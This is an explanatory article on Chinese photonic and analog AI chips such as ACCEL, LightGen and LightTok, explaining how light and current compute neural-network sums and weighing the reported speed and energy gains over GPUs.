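# Chinese photonic and analog AI chips and their reported efficiency gains over GPUs

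## What was reported, and how light and electric current can compute

Photonic and analog AI chips use light or electric currents instead of digital bits to do the arithmetic of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI. Digital chips store every number as a string of zeros and ones, whereas analog computing represents numbers with a continuous physical quantity, such as a voltage or the brightness of a beam, and calculates through the behaviour of the circuit or the light. Photonic computing uses how light spreads, interferes and reaches a detector.

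Around January 2026, the press credited several photonic and analog chips from Chinese universities with large gains over graphics processing units (GPUs), the programmable digital chips that run most AI models. Three stood out, including ACCEL, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which sorts images into categories. LightGen, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, generates images. A circuit from Peking University performs non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller ones and is used in recommendation systems and image compression.

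### The reports and the dates

TechRadar's *Not exactly a DeepSeek moment for AI accelerators* presented both ACCEL and LightGen as new chips, though only LightGen was new, and reported that they were 100 times faster than Nvidia's GPUs on some tasks. It noted that the results came from laboratories and that the chips handle narrow categories of calculation.

*All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues, 2023) described the ACCEL chip in *Nature* on 25 October 2023. Within two weeks, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Chinese scientists develop super-efficient all-analog photoelectronic chip* (2023) reported that ACCEL was more than 3,000 times faster than a top GPU and used 4,000,000 times less energy, figures that still circulate. A press story from the same weeks, Tsinghua University's *Chinese scientists create chip that can perform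 AI task 3,000 times faster*, identified the GPU as Nvidia's A100. It added that ACCEL can solve only specific problems and cannot run various programs the way a smartphone chip can.

The paper on LightGen, an optical chip, appeared in *Science* on 19 December 2025, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Scientists Achieved New Breakthrough in Next-Gen Optical Computing Chips* (2025). *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports measured speed and energy efficiency each more than two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) above those of leading electronic chips. Zhang's *Chinese team builds optical chip AI that is 100 times faster* and TechRadar both credited the work jointly to Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua, but Shanghai Jiao Tong University's own announcement, *New optical chip can help advance generative AI* (2025),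 does not mention Tsinghua. The announcement also says that with better input devices, LightGen could in theory gain seven orders of magnitude in computing power and eight in energy efficiency, though nobody has measured those gains.

Yitong Chen is the first author of both optical papers and the only author they share. Chen worked at Tsinghua when ACCEL appeared and is now an assistant professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong. The second result is therefore more a continuation of Chen's earlier work than an independent confirmation from a rival laboratory.

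A paper on the Peking University circuit followed in *Nature Communications* in 2026. In *China has developed an energy-efficient chip for AI*, Viktor Sizov (Сизов) cites the *South China Morning Post* as reporting that the circuit is 12 times faster than digital chips and uses less than 1/200 of the energy. Sizov does not name the digital chips.

Another Peking University device, easily confused with this circuit, solves matrix equations. A team including Sun Zhong described it in *Nature Electronics* on 13 October 2025. Its best-known figure is a projection. According to Peking University's website, the device could run 1,000 times faster than digital processors such as Nvidia's H100 with future improvements. The research has since led to a commercial chip, the AX100 from the Chinese developer Anatrix, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog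 chip* (November 2026).

### Matrix-vector multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix-vector multiplication, which means forming several weighted sums of the same list of numbers. The list is the vector, and the grid of weights is the matrix. Take a toy network that looks at an image of two pixels, with brightness 2 and 1, and scores it as "cat" or "dog". Suppose the weights for cat are 3 and 1, and the weights for dog are 2 and 4. The scores are:

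- cat: 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7
- dog: 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8

The network classifies the image as "dog" after four multiplications and two additions. Multiplying an input by an N-by-N matrix takes N² multiplications, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million for every image.

During training, a computer runs many examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Inference means using the finished weights on new inputs. The speed figures for ACCEL are for inference. Chen and Nazhamaiti's team did the training beforehand in software, using a digital model of the chip's optics and circuits.

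Moving data often takes a digital chip more time and energy than multiplying it. Most computers keep memory and processor apart, an arrangement called the von Neumann architecture, so the weights have to travel between the two. Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, write that this traffic largely limits the speed and energy efficiency of data-heavy work. In the toy example, a digital chip fetches four weights and two pixel values to produce two scores. GPUs reduce the problem by processing many inputs together, so that each weight they fetch serves a whole batch. They lose that saving when they process one small input at a time.

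### The same sum with electric current

A crossbar array is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores one weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. One type of cell, resistive random-access memory (RRAM), keeps its conductance when the power is off.

To multiply, the circuit applies the input numbers as voltages to one set of wires. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell equals the voltage times the conductance, which is the multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into a shared wire add up, which is the addition. Let the two pixels become 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and let the four weights become 30, 10, 20 and 40 microsiemens (the siemens is the unit of conductance). The currents on the two output wires are then:

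- cat: 30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 7 microamperes
- dog: 20 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 8 microamperes

In matrix notation this is **i** = **Gv**, where **v** is the vector of voltages, **G** the matrix of conductances and **i** the vector of currents. The circuit computes all the products and sums at once, so the number of steps does not grow with the size of the matrix. The time still depends on the hardware, because the wires have capacitance and take time to charge. The weights also stay in the cells, so less data has to move across the chip or on and off it, and *Applications and Techniques for Fast Machine Learning in Science* attributes part of the energy saving to this. The benefit is greatest when the same matrix is used for many inputs, because changing the matrix means reprogramming the cells.

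A crossbar can also run the calculation backwards. If amplifiers feed the outputs back into the grid, an engineer can inject the currents and let the voltages settle. Mannocci and colleagues give the result as **v** = −**G**⁻¹**i**, where **G**⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. Ignoring the minus sign, injecting 7 and 8 microamperes into the toy grid would bring the voltages to 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The circuit has then solved the equations 3a + b = 7 and 2a + 4b = 8. Anatrix's chief executive, Xiang Rui, described the AX100 in similar terms to the Chinese press, saying that the chip represents an equation as a circuit and that the answer can be read once the circuit reaches equilibrium.

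### The same sum with light

The optical method depends on diffraction, the spreading of light after it passes a small opening or structure. A diffractive layer is a finely patterned plate, such as glass etched to different depths. Each point of the plate delays the light passing through it by some fraction of a wavelength, a delay called a phase shift. Behind the plate, the light from each point spreads out and overlaps with the light from the others, so a single spot on a detector can receive light from the whole plate.

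These contributions add as waves. Suppose two waves with amplitudes 2 and 1 meet at a spot. If they arrive in step, the combined amplitude is 3. If one lags by half a wavelength, they partly cancel and leave 1. By choosing the phase shifts, a designer decides which inputs reinforce each other at which spot. The light wave E at spot j is

E_j = Σ_k h_jk t_k x_k

Here x_k is the light arriving at point k of the plate, t_k is the phase shift there, and h_jk describes how the light changes from point k to spot j. The formula is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights h_jk t_k, so a plate followed by empty space multiplies a vector by a matrix.

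Training can change only the phase shifts t_k, while the wavelength and the distances fix every h_jk. A plate with 1,000 points in front of 100 detector spots acts as a matrix of 100,000 entries, but training can adjust only 1,000 numbers. Researchers often call each point a photonic neuron. LightGen has more than two million of them, but that number is not equivalent to a digital model's parameter count.

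The plate uses no power, and light passes through it almost instantly. In one version of the ACCEL experiment, the plate was 15 centimetres from the sensor, and light covers that distance in half a nanosecond (half a billionth of a second). The light source, the detectors and the electronics around them take most of the time and energy.

A detector measures brightness, which is the square of the amplitude, so the combined waves of amplitude 3 and 1 would register as 9 and 1. Neural networks need a nonlinear step like this between layers, because two matrix multiplications in a row amount to a single one. ACCEL uses photodiodes, sensors that turn light into current, for this step.

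### Converters and units of performance

Analog hardware usually has to exchange numbers with digital hardware. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns a stored number into a voltage or a brightness, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) measures an analog signal and records it as bits. In ordinary machine vision, many ADCs digitize the camera's picture before a processor analyses it. Chen and colleagues say in the ACCEL paper that this stage uses considerable energy and lowers frame rates. Their chip instead passes the currents from its light sensors straight into an analog circuit.

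AI chip makers state speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, and normally count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Press reports gave ACCEL's speed as 4.6 petaflops, a unit that counts floating-point operations, or calculations in a particular digital number format. The paper's figure is 4.6 peta-operations per second, or 4,600 TOPS, and these are analog operations of much lower precision.

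Energy efficiency is measured in TOPS per watt (TOPS/W). A watt is one joule per second, so 1 TOPS/W means a trillion operations per joule. The ACCEL paper reports about 0.52 TOPS/W for GPUs and 74,800 TOPS/W for ACCEL.

Latency is the time from the arrival of an input to the result, and it can be long even on a chip that performs many operations per second. A processor that takes in 1,000 images together and finishes them all after 10 milliseconds handles 100,000 images a second, but each image waits the full 10 milliseconds. ACCEL's best-known ratio, a factor of 3,000, is for latency on single images. In operations per second, the authors claim a lead of about one order of magnitude over the best existing processors.

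### Why analog results carry noise

A digital circuit only has to tell a zero from a one, so a small disturbance in a voltage normally leaves the number intact. In an analog circuit the voltage is the number, and every disturbance changes the result. For a crossbar, Mannocci and colleagues write the real output as

**i** = (**G** + δ**G**)(**v** + δ**v**) + δ**i**

where each δ is an error. The conductances are off because programming a cell is imprecise, because the stored value can drift over time and because the wires' own resistance lowers the voltage along the way. DACs introduce errors into the input voltages, while ADCs and the other readout circuits add theirs to the output.

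Such errors can change an answer. Suppose that in the toy grid the cell meant to hold 30 microsiemens holds 33, and the cells meant to hold 20 and 40 hold 18 and 36, all off by a tenth. The cat current becomes 7.6 microamperes and the dog current 7.2, so the network's answer changes to "cat". If the correct scores had been 7 and 20, the same errors would not have changed the answer. Neural networks that only have to pick the largest score therefore tolerate analog hardware fairly well, while scientific simulation and other work that needs exact values does not. The Peking University researchers behind the October 2025 device called precision "the central bottleneck of analogue computing".

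Errors in optical chips come from misaligned parts, imperfectly made plates and shot noise, which occurs because light arrives as separate photons at random moments. A detector that collects 100 photons on average will typically be off by about 10, or 10 percent. With 10,000 photons, the typical error is about 100, or 1 percent. Running an optical chip faster under the same light shortens each exposure, so the detector collects fewer photons and the signal is noisier.

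The three chips differ in medium, task and hardware, and their headline ratios have different baselines:

| Chip | Medium | Task | What the team built | Headline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL (2023) | Light, then electric current | Classifying images and short video sequences | Etched glass plates in front of a chip with 32 × 32 light sensors | Over 3,000 times faster and 4,000,000 times less energy than an Nvidia A100 |
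| LightGen (2025) | Light | Generating and altering images and 3D scenes | Optical chip with more than two million photonic neurons | Over 100 times faster and more energy-efficient than leading electronic chips |
| Peking University NMF circuit (2026) | Electric current | Recommendation and image compression | Analog circuit; size not given in Sizov's summary | 12 times faster and over 200 times less energy than unnamed digital chips |

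## ACCEL: classifying images with diffraction and photocurrents

ACCEL, short for "all-analog chip combining electronics and light", classifies an image in two stages. An etched glass plate first redistributes the light from the image, and an electronic circuit then adds and subtracts the currents that this light produces in an array of sensors.

### From light to a label

Suppose ACCEL has to decide whether a picture shows a horse, an ambulance or a wardrobe. A lens forms an image of the scene on the glass plate, called a phase mask, which sits where a camera's sensor would be. The mask's phase shifts were set during training so that the three kinds of picture produce different patterns of light on the sensor behind it.

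The sensor is a grid of 32 × 32 photodiodes, each producing a current proportional to the brightness at its position. Two shared wires, a positive and a negative computing line, run through the grid. Each photodiode has a small block of static random-access memory (SRAM) beside it, a type of digital memory that keeps its contents while the power is on. A bit in this memory sets switches that connect the photodiode to one line or the other.

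The circuit then works out a score for each category in turn:

1. It charges both lines to the same voltage, while the memory sets the switches of all 1,024 photodiodes for "horse".
2. The photocurrents drain the lines. The line with the larger total current loses voltage faster.
3. After a fixed time, a subtractor compares how far the two lines have dropped. The difference is the score for "horse".
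4. The circuit recharges the lines and repeats the process for "ambulance" and then for "wardrobe".

A comparator, a circuit that detects which voltage is higher, picks the label with the best score. The three rounds together take 72 nanoseconds.

### The calculation in symbols

Chen and colleagues give the score for category j as

ΔV_j = (t_a / C_L) Σ_i w_ij I_i

Here I_i is the current from photodiode i. The weight w_ij is +1 if the switches connect that photodiode to the positive line for category j, and −1 if they connect it to the negative line. The sum runs over all 1,024 photodiodes. The accumulating time t_a is how long the currents drain the lines, and C_L is the capacitance of a line, meaning the charge it loses for each volt it drops. Multiplying current by time gives the lost charge, and dividing that by the capacitance gives a voltage.

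For example, a simplified sensor might have four photodiodes that produce 4, 1, 3 and 2 nanoamperes. If the weights for "horse" are +1, −1, +1 and −1, the sum is 4 − 1 + 3 − 2 = 4. If the weights for "ambulance" are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the sum is 4 + 1 − 3 − 2 = 0. The comparator selects "horse" because its sum is larger.

The formula assumes that both lines have the same capacitance, but a line's capacitance grows with the number of photodiodes on it. If one line had 600 photodiodes and the other had 424, equal currents would produce unequal voltage drops. The chip therefore has two modules that add capacitance to make the lines match.

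For the system as a whole, the formula is

**V_o** = b f(w**x**)

The vector **x** is the input image, and the matrix w describes the combined effect of the mask and the diffraction behind it. The function f is the response of the photodiodes, b is the matrix of electronic weights, and **V_o** is the list of output voltages. The weights w_ij in the first formula are the entries of b, not of the optical matrix w.

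The step f is nonlinear because a photodiode responds to the square of the wave's amplitude. Without this nonlinearity, ACCEL would be a single-layer network. In simulations on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the optical stage alone classified 66% of images correctly and the electronic stage alone 89%. Together they reached 98%, about the same accuracy as a three-layer digital network.

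### Doing without converters

Digitizing images takes a conventional system a lot of energy and time because a picture of 256 × 256 pixels requires 65,536 conversions. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025) notes that analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) with higher resolution can improve the performance of photonic hardware but use more power. In its all-analog mode, ACCEL needs no ADC because the comparator works directly on the voltages.

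The mask can also help a system that still uses digital processing. In another MNIST simulation, the optical stage condensed each 28 × 28-pixel image into 16 values. A digital network then classified the digits as accurately from these values as from the original 784 pixels, with 98% fewer conversions. Chen's team expects less compression on harder tasks.

Some of ACCEL's best results depend on digital processing. For still images, the team added one layer of 16 × 10 digital weights, which turns 16 output voltages into scores for ten categories. A 10-bit ADC connects this layer to the chip.

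### The laboratory set-up

The electronic chip measures about 2.3 by 2.0 millimetres, but the complete experimental setup was much larger. In most tests, the light came from a 532-nanometre green laser. A spatial light modulator (SLM), an electronically controlled panel that writes a pattern onto a beam of light, produced the test images. ACCEL therefore usually classified stored pictures projected by a laser, not objects in a room.

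The mask was either an etched plate of silicon dioxide or a second SLM that shifted the phase of the light. The plates were 0.6 millimetres thick, with eight etching depths of up to about one micrometre. A single mask sat 150 millimetres from the sensor. When the researchers used two, they placed them 140 millimetres apart, with the second 145 millimetres from the sensor.

These gaps were long because the mask patterns were coarse. Finer features spread light at wider angles, so the waves mix over a shorter distance. The smallest features in the experiment were 9.2 micrometres wide and spread green light by about 3 degrees. The simulation that reached 98% on MNIST assumed features of 3 micrometres and a gap of 3 millimetres. So the compact ACCEL, with the mask almost touching the sensor, is a simulated design, and the measured accuracies come from the longer version.

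### Accuracy in the experiments

| Task | All-analog | With a digital layer |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 10 categories | 90.9% | 97.1% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), 10 categories | 80.9% | 85.5% |
| Cursive Japanese characters (KMNIST), 10 categories | 67.6% | 74.6% |
| Photographs (ImageNet), 3 categories | 80.7% with one mask, 82.0% with two | – |
| Direction of a vehicle in short videos, 5 categories | – | 92.6% |

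The paper's abstract lists 85.5% for clothing, 82.0% for photographs and 92.6% for video. Only the figure for photographs is an all-analog result.

For the first three tasks, the mask was an SLM, and the team tested ACCEL on the first 1,000 images of each test set. With 1,000 images, chance alone can move accuracy by about two percentage points. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 98% accuracy in simulation and 90.9% in the experiment to the coarser mask.

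The hardest still images in the tests were photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and the researchers used etched plates to classify them. Tests of digital networks commonly use 1,000 ImageNet categories, while ACCEL had to separate only three: sorrel horses, ambulances and wardrobes. It scored 82.0%, compared with 75.3% for a three-layer digital network in which every input connects to every neuron. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, scored 85.3%. Convolutional networks search for the same local patterns across the whole picture. In simulation, ACCEL reached 84.0% with six masks, still slightly below LeNet-5. The comparison supports a claim that ACCEL can match small digital networks on a simple task, but it is weak evidence of how ACCEL would perform at modern image recognition.

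The video test used artificial three-frame traffic scenes, in which one of 15 vehicles moved up, down, left, right or along the line of sight. ACCEL produced 16 outputs per frame, comparators reduced each output to a single bit, and a digital memory stored the 48 bits from all three frames. A digital layer then chose among the five directions. ACCEL itself does not store earlier frames, so it could not have recognized movement without the digital chip.

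### Low light and a phone flashlight

Because short exposures make shot noise worse, Chen's team included noise in the training and measured accuracy at different light levels. The brighter setting delivered 5 femtojoules (5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per square micrometre per frame, and a dim one delivered 0.14 femtojoules, or roughly 375 photons per square micrometre.

At the dim setting, noise badly disrupted the images the sensor recorded without a mask. The mask concentrated more of the light in small regions, where the signal stood out better from the noise. ACCEL's accuracy was up to 29.4% higher than that of the optical or electronic stage alone.

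In the video test, ACCEL's mask improved accuracy in bright light by only 1.8 percentage points over the electronic stage alone, or nine of the 500 test sequences. When the researchers dimmed the light, the electronic stage alone became much less accurate, while ACCEL's accuracy stayed high, even above that of a three-layer digital network.

In another test, the team lit a moving pattern of a vehicle with a mobile phone flashlight instead of a laser. Flashlight waves do not stay in step as laser waves do, so they interfere less predictably. A smaller aperture in the imaging system reduces this problem but lets less light through. ACCEL identified the direction of motion correctly in 85 of 100 samples. The result suggests that such a chip could work on ordinary light from a scene, without a laser or a separate camera, but the sample was small and the target was a simple test pattern.

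### Adaptive training and digital twins

Chen and colleagues adjusted the mask's phase shifts and the electronic weights together during software training, but the resulting values suit an ideal device. In a real device, flaws in the mask and its alignment change the pattern of light that reaches the sensor.

To correct this, the team developed adaptive training, which uses the photodiode array's sensor mode to record patterns of light like a camera. The researchers show the assembled device up to a tenth of the training images, record the patterns that actually reach the array, and retrain the electronic weights on them without changing the mask.

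In simulations, adaptive training reduced the loss of accuracy from each of three kinds of error: random mask errors of about an eighth of a wavelength, a shift of one photodiode column and a rotation of 5 degrees. But it cannot recover information that does not reach the sensor because the mask was badly made. Each assembled device also needs its own measurements, because errors differ from device to device.

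Uncorrected errors can reduce an optical network's accuracy to near chance. In *In Situ Training of Optical Neural Networks by Coding Agents*, Oguz, Christian and colleagues (2026) trained two phase masks on an ideal model to tell apart the digits 0, 1 and 2. The masks scored 98% in simulation but 35% on the real optics, barely better than guessing. Training on a model calibrated to the actual device raised the accuracy on the optics to 96.3%, but the calibration required about 67,000 camera images. The researchers also let a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, experiment with the device and redesign the masks. With notes from an earlier session, the agent reached 96.8% using fewer measurements. These masks were patterns on a spatial light modulator (SLM), which software can change at any time. ACCEL's etched plates can't be changed, so its corrections have to come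 from the electronics.

A calibrated model of this kind is often called a digital twin. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for an optical system at Tsinghua, described in *Digital twin optical computing system*. They measured how the system responded under different settings and built software that reproduces those responses. Developers can train the system for a task entirely in software and then load the finished settings into the hardware.

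The main difference from ACCEL is the order of work. Chen's team trained on an idealized model and corrected the electronic weights after assembly, whereas Sun's team measured the real system first and trained on a model that included its flaws, so the settings needed no further adjustment. Compuscript's *Digital Twin Platform Opens New Path to Faster, Hardware-Free Optical Computing Development* (2026) gives the accuracy on handwritten digits as 98.09% for the digital twin and 98.11% for the hardware. Both scored 83.07% on coloured pictures of clothing and shoes. Training for a gold-trading exercise took 10.7 minutes on the twin and about 1.74 days on the hardware.

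A digital twin also lets several people work at once. Without one, researchers usually wait for access to a single device, and each has to readjust it before starting, according to AlphaGalileo's *Digital Twin Optical Computing System*.

It is less clear how well the method would work for ACCEL. Sun and colleagues tested it on an integrated silicon chip running at 10 gigahertz, not on plates separated by 15 centimetres of air. According to the review *Metadevices that compute* (2026), training on a digital twin works well when the model is accurate but can fail to transfer when the hardware differs from it. *TRON* (2026) reports a large gap between model and hardware in an optical network based on random mixing of light, and addresses it by starting training in software and finishing on the hardware.

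### What can change after manufacture

ACCEL's electronic weights are reprogrammable. Each photodiode has 16 bits of memory, one for each possible output, so the chip stores 16,384 binary weights and can sort images into at most 16 categories in all-analog mode. More memory per photodiode would raise that limit.

A single etched mask can serve several tasks, even though it can't be changed once made. Chen and colleagues trained one mask on digits, clothing and Japanese characters together, then loaded different electronic weights for each task. Accuracy was only slightly lower than with a separate mask for each. A spatial light modulator (SLM) would make the optical stage programmable too, but unlike an etched mask, it needs power.

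### A later sensor that produces tokens

ACCEL was built to produce a label or a handful of voltages, but many newer vision models are transformers, which represent an image as tokens. They cut the image into square patches and convert each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the rest of the model processes. Each number is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels, so an analog sensor can in principle calculate it.

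In August 2026, researchers at Nanjing University and the National University of Singapore presented LightTok, a sensor that does this (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026). Its 32 × 32 pixels are made from a single layer of molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor. Miao Feng of Nanjing University told Li (*Chinese team develops intelligent vision sensor*, 2026) that drones, satellites and small robots could use it to save power.

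The supplement to *Direct light-to-token conversion with integrated 2D photosensitive memory* (2026) explains how each LightTok pixel both measures light and stores the measurement. When light hits a pixel under the right voltages, charge moves onto an insulated electrode and stays there. The trapped charge changes how easily the pixel conducts current, so the brightness is stored as a conductance, with 41 distinct levels in the main experiment. The circuit then applies the model's weights as voltages, and the currents from all the pixels in a patch add up to one number of the token. This reverses the arrangement in an ordinary crossbar, where the cells hold the weights and the voltages carry the input. LightTok still needs an ADC to convert each finished sum.

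Xinhua reported 87.3% accuracy in image recognition, close to that of conventional software. The team used the measured response of its devices for this evaluation. On the array itself, the researchers demonstrated a smaller token calculation, using patches of 3 × 3 pixels from a black-and-white picture of an airplane.

Xinhua also reported that LightTok was more than ten times as energy-efficient at making tokens. The supplement gives a factor of 14.3, but this is an estimate for a larger sensor with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The estimate combines circuit simulations, component data sheets and currents scaled up from nine pixels to 256.

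The estimate also assumes, questionably, that the conventional system reads, digitizes and transfers all 256 pixels again for every number in a token. In the supplement's example a token has 768 numbers, and a digital processor could read the patch once, store it and reuse it for all of them. On the supplement's own figures, a token would then take about 46 nanojoules plus the energy for memory access, compared with about 1,340 nanojoules for LightTok. LightTok could therefore use more energy than the conventional system.

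Speed is another obstacle. Each sum in the prototype takes 4 microseconds to settle, although Miao told Xinhua that the technology could provide vision with almost no delay. At that rate, calculating 768 numbers one after another for each of the 196 patches in a standard 224 × 224 pixel image would take about 0.6 seconds. Most of the settling time comes from the wiring on the circuit board, so a more integrated chip could settle faster.

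*What Should a Sensor Output?* recounts that currents in a small array added up much as expected, but in a larger one, differences between pixels, wire resistance, poor contacts and leakage all distorted the sum.

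## LightGen: generating images inside an optical chip

LightGen turns a picture into about a hundred spots of light and then forms a new picture from those spots. ACCEL only has to choose a label, so it can discard most of the light pattern it receives, but an image generator has to produce a value for every pixel, which means 262,144 values for a 512 × 512 picture.

The design follows the variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses images into short lists of numbers and generates images from such lists.

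### How a variational autoencoder works

A digital VAE consists of an encoder and a decoder with a bottleneck between them. A VAE for pictures of dogs works in three steps:

1. The encoder reads a picture and calculates a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the bottleneck. For the first number, these might be 1.2 and 0.3.
2. The program draws a random number ε from a bell curve centred on zero and calculates z = μ + εσ. If ε is −0.5, z is 1.05.
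3. The decoder turns the list of z values into a picture.

The z values are called latent variables, and all their possible combinations form the latent space. After training, a user can skip the encoder and give the decoder new z values to generate a picture of a dog that appears in none of the training pictures.

This only works if most points in the latent space lead to a sensible picture. The review *Machine-learning-assisted photonic device development* gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

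D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z)) − E[log p(x|z)]

The second term is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the decoder's picture differs more from the original picture x. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution of z is from a fixed reference distribution, called the prior. The prior is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For one latent variable, the KL divergence is then ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is about 1.47 when μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.3, and zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Without this term, the encoder could place the training pictures far apart with tiny spreads. A randomly chosen z would then usually fall in a gap between them, and the decoder would produce a meaningless picture.

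### The optical version

LightGen does both the encoding and the generating with light. A summary by a photonic computing company, Lightelligence's *All-optical chips for large-scale intelligent vision generation* (2026), describes an encoder made of diffractive metasurfaces, an array of single-mode fibres that serves as an "optical latent space", and a generator behind it. The steps correspond roughly as follows:

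| Step | Digital VAE | LightGen |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixel values in memory | A modulator writes the picture onto a laser beam |
| Encoding | A network calculates μ and σ | Light diffracts through the first set of metasurfaces |
| Latent variables | A short list of numbers | Amplitude and phase of the light in each fibre |
| Random variation | A random number ε | Small fluctuations in how light enters the fibres |
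| Generating | A second network calculates the pixels | Light from the fibres diffracts through the second set of metasurfaces |
| Output | Pixel values in memory | A camera records the brightness |

The match is weakest in the row on random variation, because a digital encoder calculates a separate σ for each picture and each latent variable, while the size of the optical fluctuations depends largely on the device.

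"Metasurface" normally refers to structures smaller than the wavelength of light. LightGen's points are 3 micrometres wide, more than five times the wavelength of its green laser, so its layers resemble finer versions of ACCEL's etched plates.

Yitong Chen had already used fibres as a latent space at Tsinghua University. The university's *All-Optical Encoder-Decoder for High-Performance Image Communication* (2024) describes a 2023 device that sends pictures through a bundle of single-mode fibres. Diffractive layers encode the picture, an array of small lenses focuses each region of the resulting light into its own fibre, and more diffractive layers at the far end rebuild the picture. The researchers treated noise during transmission as random variation in the latent space. In tests on medical scans, the device still reproduced the shape of adrenal glands after 87-fold compression, when a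 standard digital compression method had lost the details.

The 2023 device was meant to reproduce its input image, whereas LightGen uses the same kind of bottleneck to generate images that differ from the input. Tsinghua University called the earlier device the first all-optical generative neural network. Shanghai Jiao Tong University therefore makes a narrower claim for LightGen, that it is the first all-optical chip to support large-scale generative models.

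Other groups have used optics for only the encoder or the decoder. In *Optical generative models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Los Angeles, used a digital encoder to turn random noise into phase patterns and an optical decoder to turn those patterns into images. In *Probabilistic image generation conditioned on an optical latent code*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used an optical encoder to compress a handwritten digit into 16 bits and a digital network to generate new digits from that code.

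### Why a single-mode fibre reduces the dimension

The dimension of a signal is the number of independent values needed to describe it. A beam carrying a 512 × 512 picture has hundreds of thousands, which a VAE has to reduce to a short list. A digital network can do this easily by multiplying the values by a matrix with many columns and few rows, but light spreading through free space has no built-in way to reduce their number. A system could detect the light, shorten the list electronically and use it to drive a new beam, but these conversions would use up much of the time that the optics had saved.

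A fibre can do the narrowing because it only carries certain patterns of light, called modes, which keep their shape as they travel. The wider the fibre's core, the more modes it carries. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching physical limits of latent dimensionality in optical computing*, give the approximate number of modes for flat light channels on a chip as

Q ≈ (2W / λ) √(n_high² − n_low²)

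Here W is the width of the channel, λ is the wavelength, and n_high and n_low are the highest and lowest values of the effective refractive index, a measure of how much a material slows light. One of their channels was 2.2 micrometres wide and carried five modes, and another was 20.6 micrometres wide and carried 65. Fibres follow the same trend, and one with a narrow enough core carries a single mode.

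In LightGen, each fibre reduces a whole patch of light to one value:

1. Light from the encoder reaches the end of the fibre as some pattern E(x, y).
2. The fibre's own mode is a round spot F(x, y), brightest in the middle. Only the part of E that matches this spot can travel along the fibre.
3. The rest of the light leaks out.
4. At the far end, the same round spot always emerges. Only its amplitude and phase depend on what went in.

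The amplitude and phase together form one complex number, which is the overlap of the two patterns:

z = ∬ E(x, y) F*(x, y) dx dy

The star denotes the complex conjugate, which is needed to account for phase correctly. The integral sums the incoming light, weighted by the fibre's mode.

A simplified fibre might receive light at four points and weight each amplitude by 0.5. Incoming amplitudes of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give an overlap of 0.5 × 6 = 3, and so do amplitudes of 1, 2, 2 and 1. Because the fibre reduces four values to one, these two patterns can't be distinguished beyond it. A pattern of 1, −1, 1 and −1 gives an overlap of zero, so none of its light gets through.

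Zhao and colleagues point out that an optical processor loses information when it has fewer modes than its input has dimensions, which can make the processor useless. In a VAE, the loss is intentional. Training shapes the encoder's metasurfaces so that the features needed for the output match the fibres' modes, while other details leak away.

Phase matters as much as amplitude. If the four incoming amplitudes were −3, −1, −1 and −1, the overlap would be −3, and the spot leaving the fibre would be as bright as before but half a wavelength out of step. A camera pointed at that spot alone would not detect the change, but the generator's output would change because light from different fibres interferes there. Each fibre therefore carries two real numbers. LightGen's array has 10 × 10 fibres, which Lightelligence counts as 100 dimensions.

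To check whether these dimensions captured anything useful, Chen's team encoded pictures of dogs and plotted the results with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data on a flat map. Dogs with different coat colours formed separate clusters, although no one had labelled the colours. This suggests that pictures sharing a visible feature produce similar values in the fibres, a more modest claim than Shanghai Jiao Tong University's statement that the chip enables light to "understand" semantics.

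The optics also limit what the generator can draw. Diffraction and fibre coupling are both weighted sums of the light wave, and glass does not add a nonlinear step at ordinary laser power. The brightness at the camera is therefore

I(x, y) = |Σ_k z_k P_k(x, y)|²

where P_k is the pattern that fibre k would produce alone. Every picture from one generator is a mixture of the same 100 patterns, which the etching fixes in advance. Squaring the sum adds variety, because it brings in products of pairs of patterns. A digital decoder, however, usually has a nonlinear step after each of many layers. Members of the LightGen group, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Photonic computing chips under the speed-complexity trade-off*, count powerful nonlinear operations among the things that remain difficult in pure optics.

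### What two million photonic neurons are

In the LightGen paper, Chen and colleagues name three obstacles to optical image generation: the small scale of earlier chips, training algorithms that need a known correct output for every input, and slow conversion between dimensions, which the fibre array avoids.

Earlier photonic chips built from interferometers or ring-shaped light channels usually had a few dozen to a few hundred neurons. Such a chip has to split a large image into patches and process them one by one, which can leave visible seams. LightGen has more than two million neurons in a stack of layers with a footprint of 136.5 square millimetres, about the size of a fingernail, and processes the whole image at once.

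Each neuron is a tiny square of glass etched to one of eight heights, which fixes its phase shift. It has no memory and applies no threshold.

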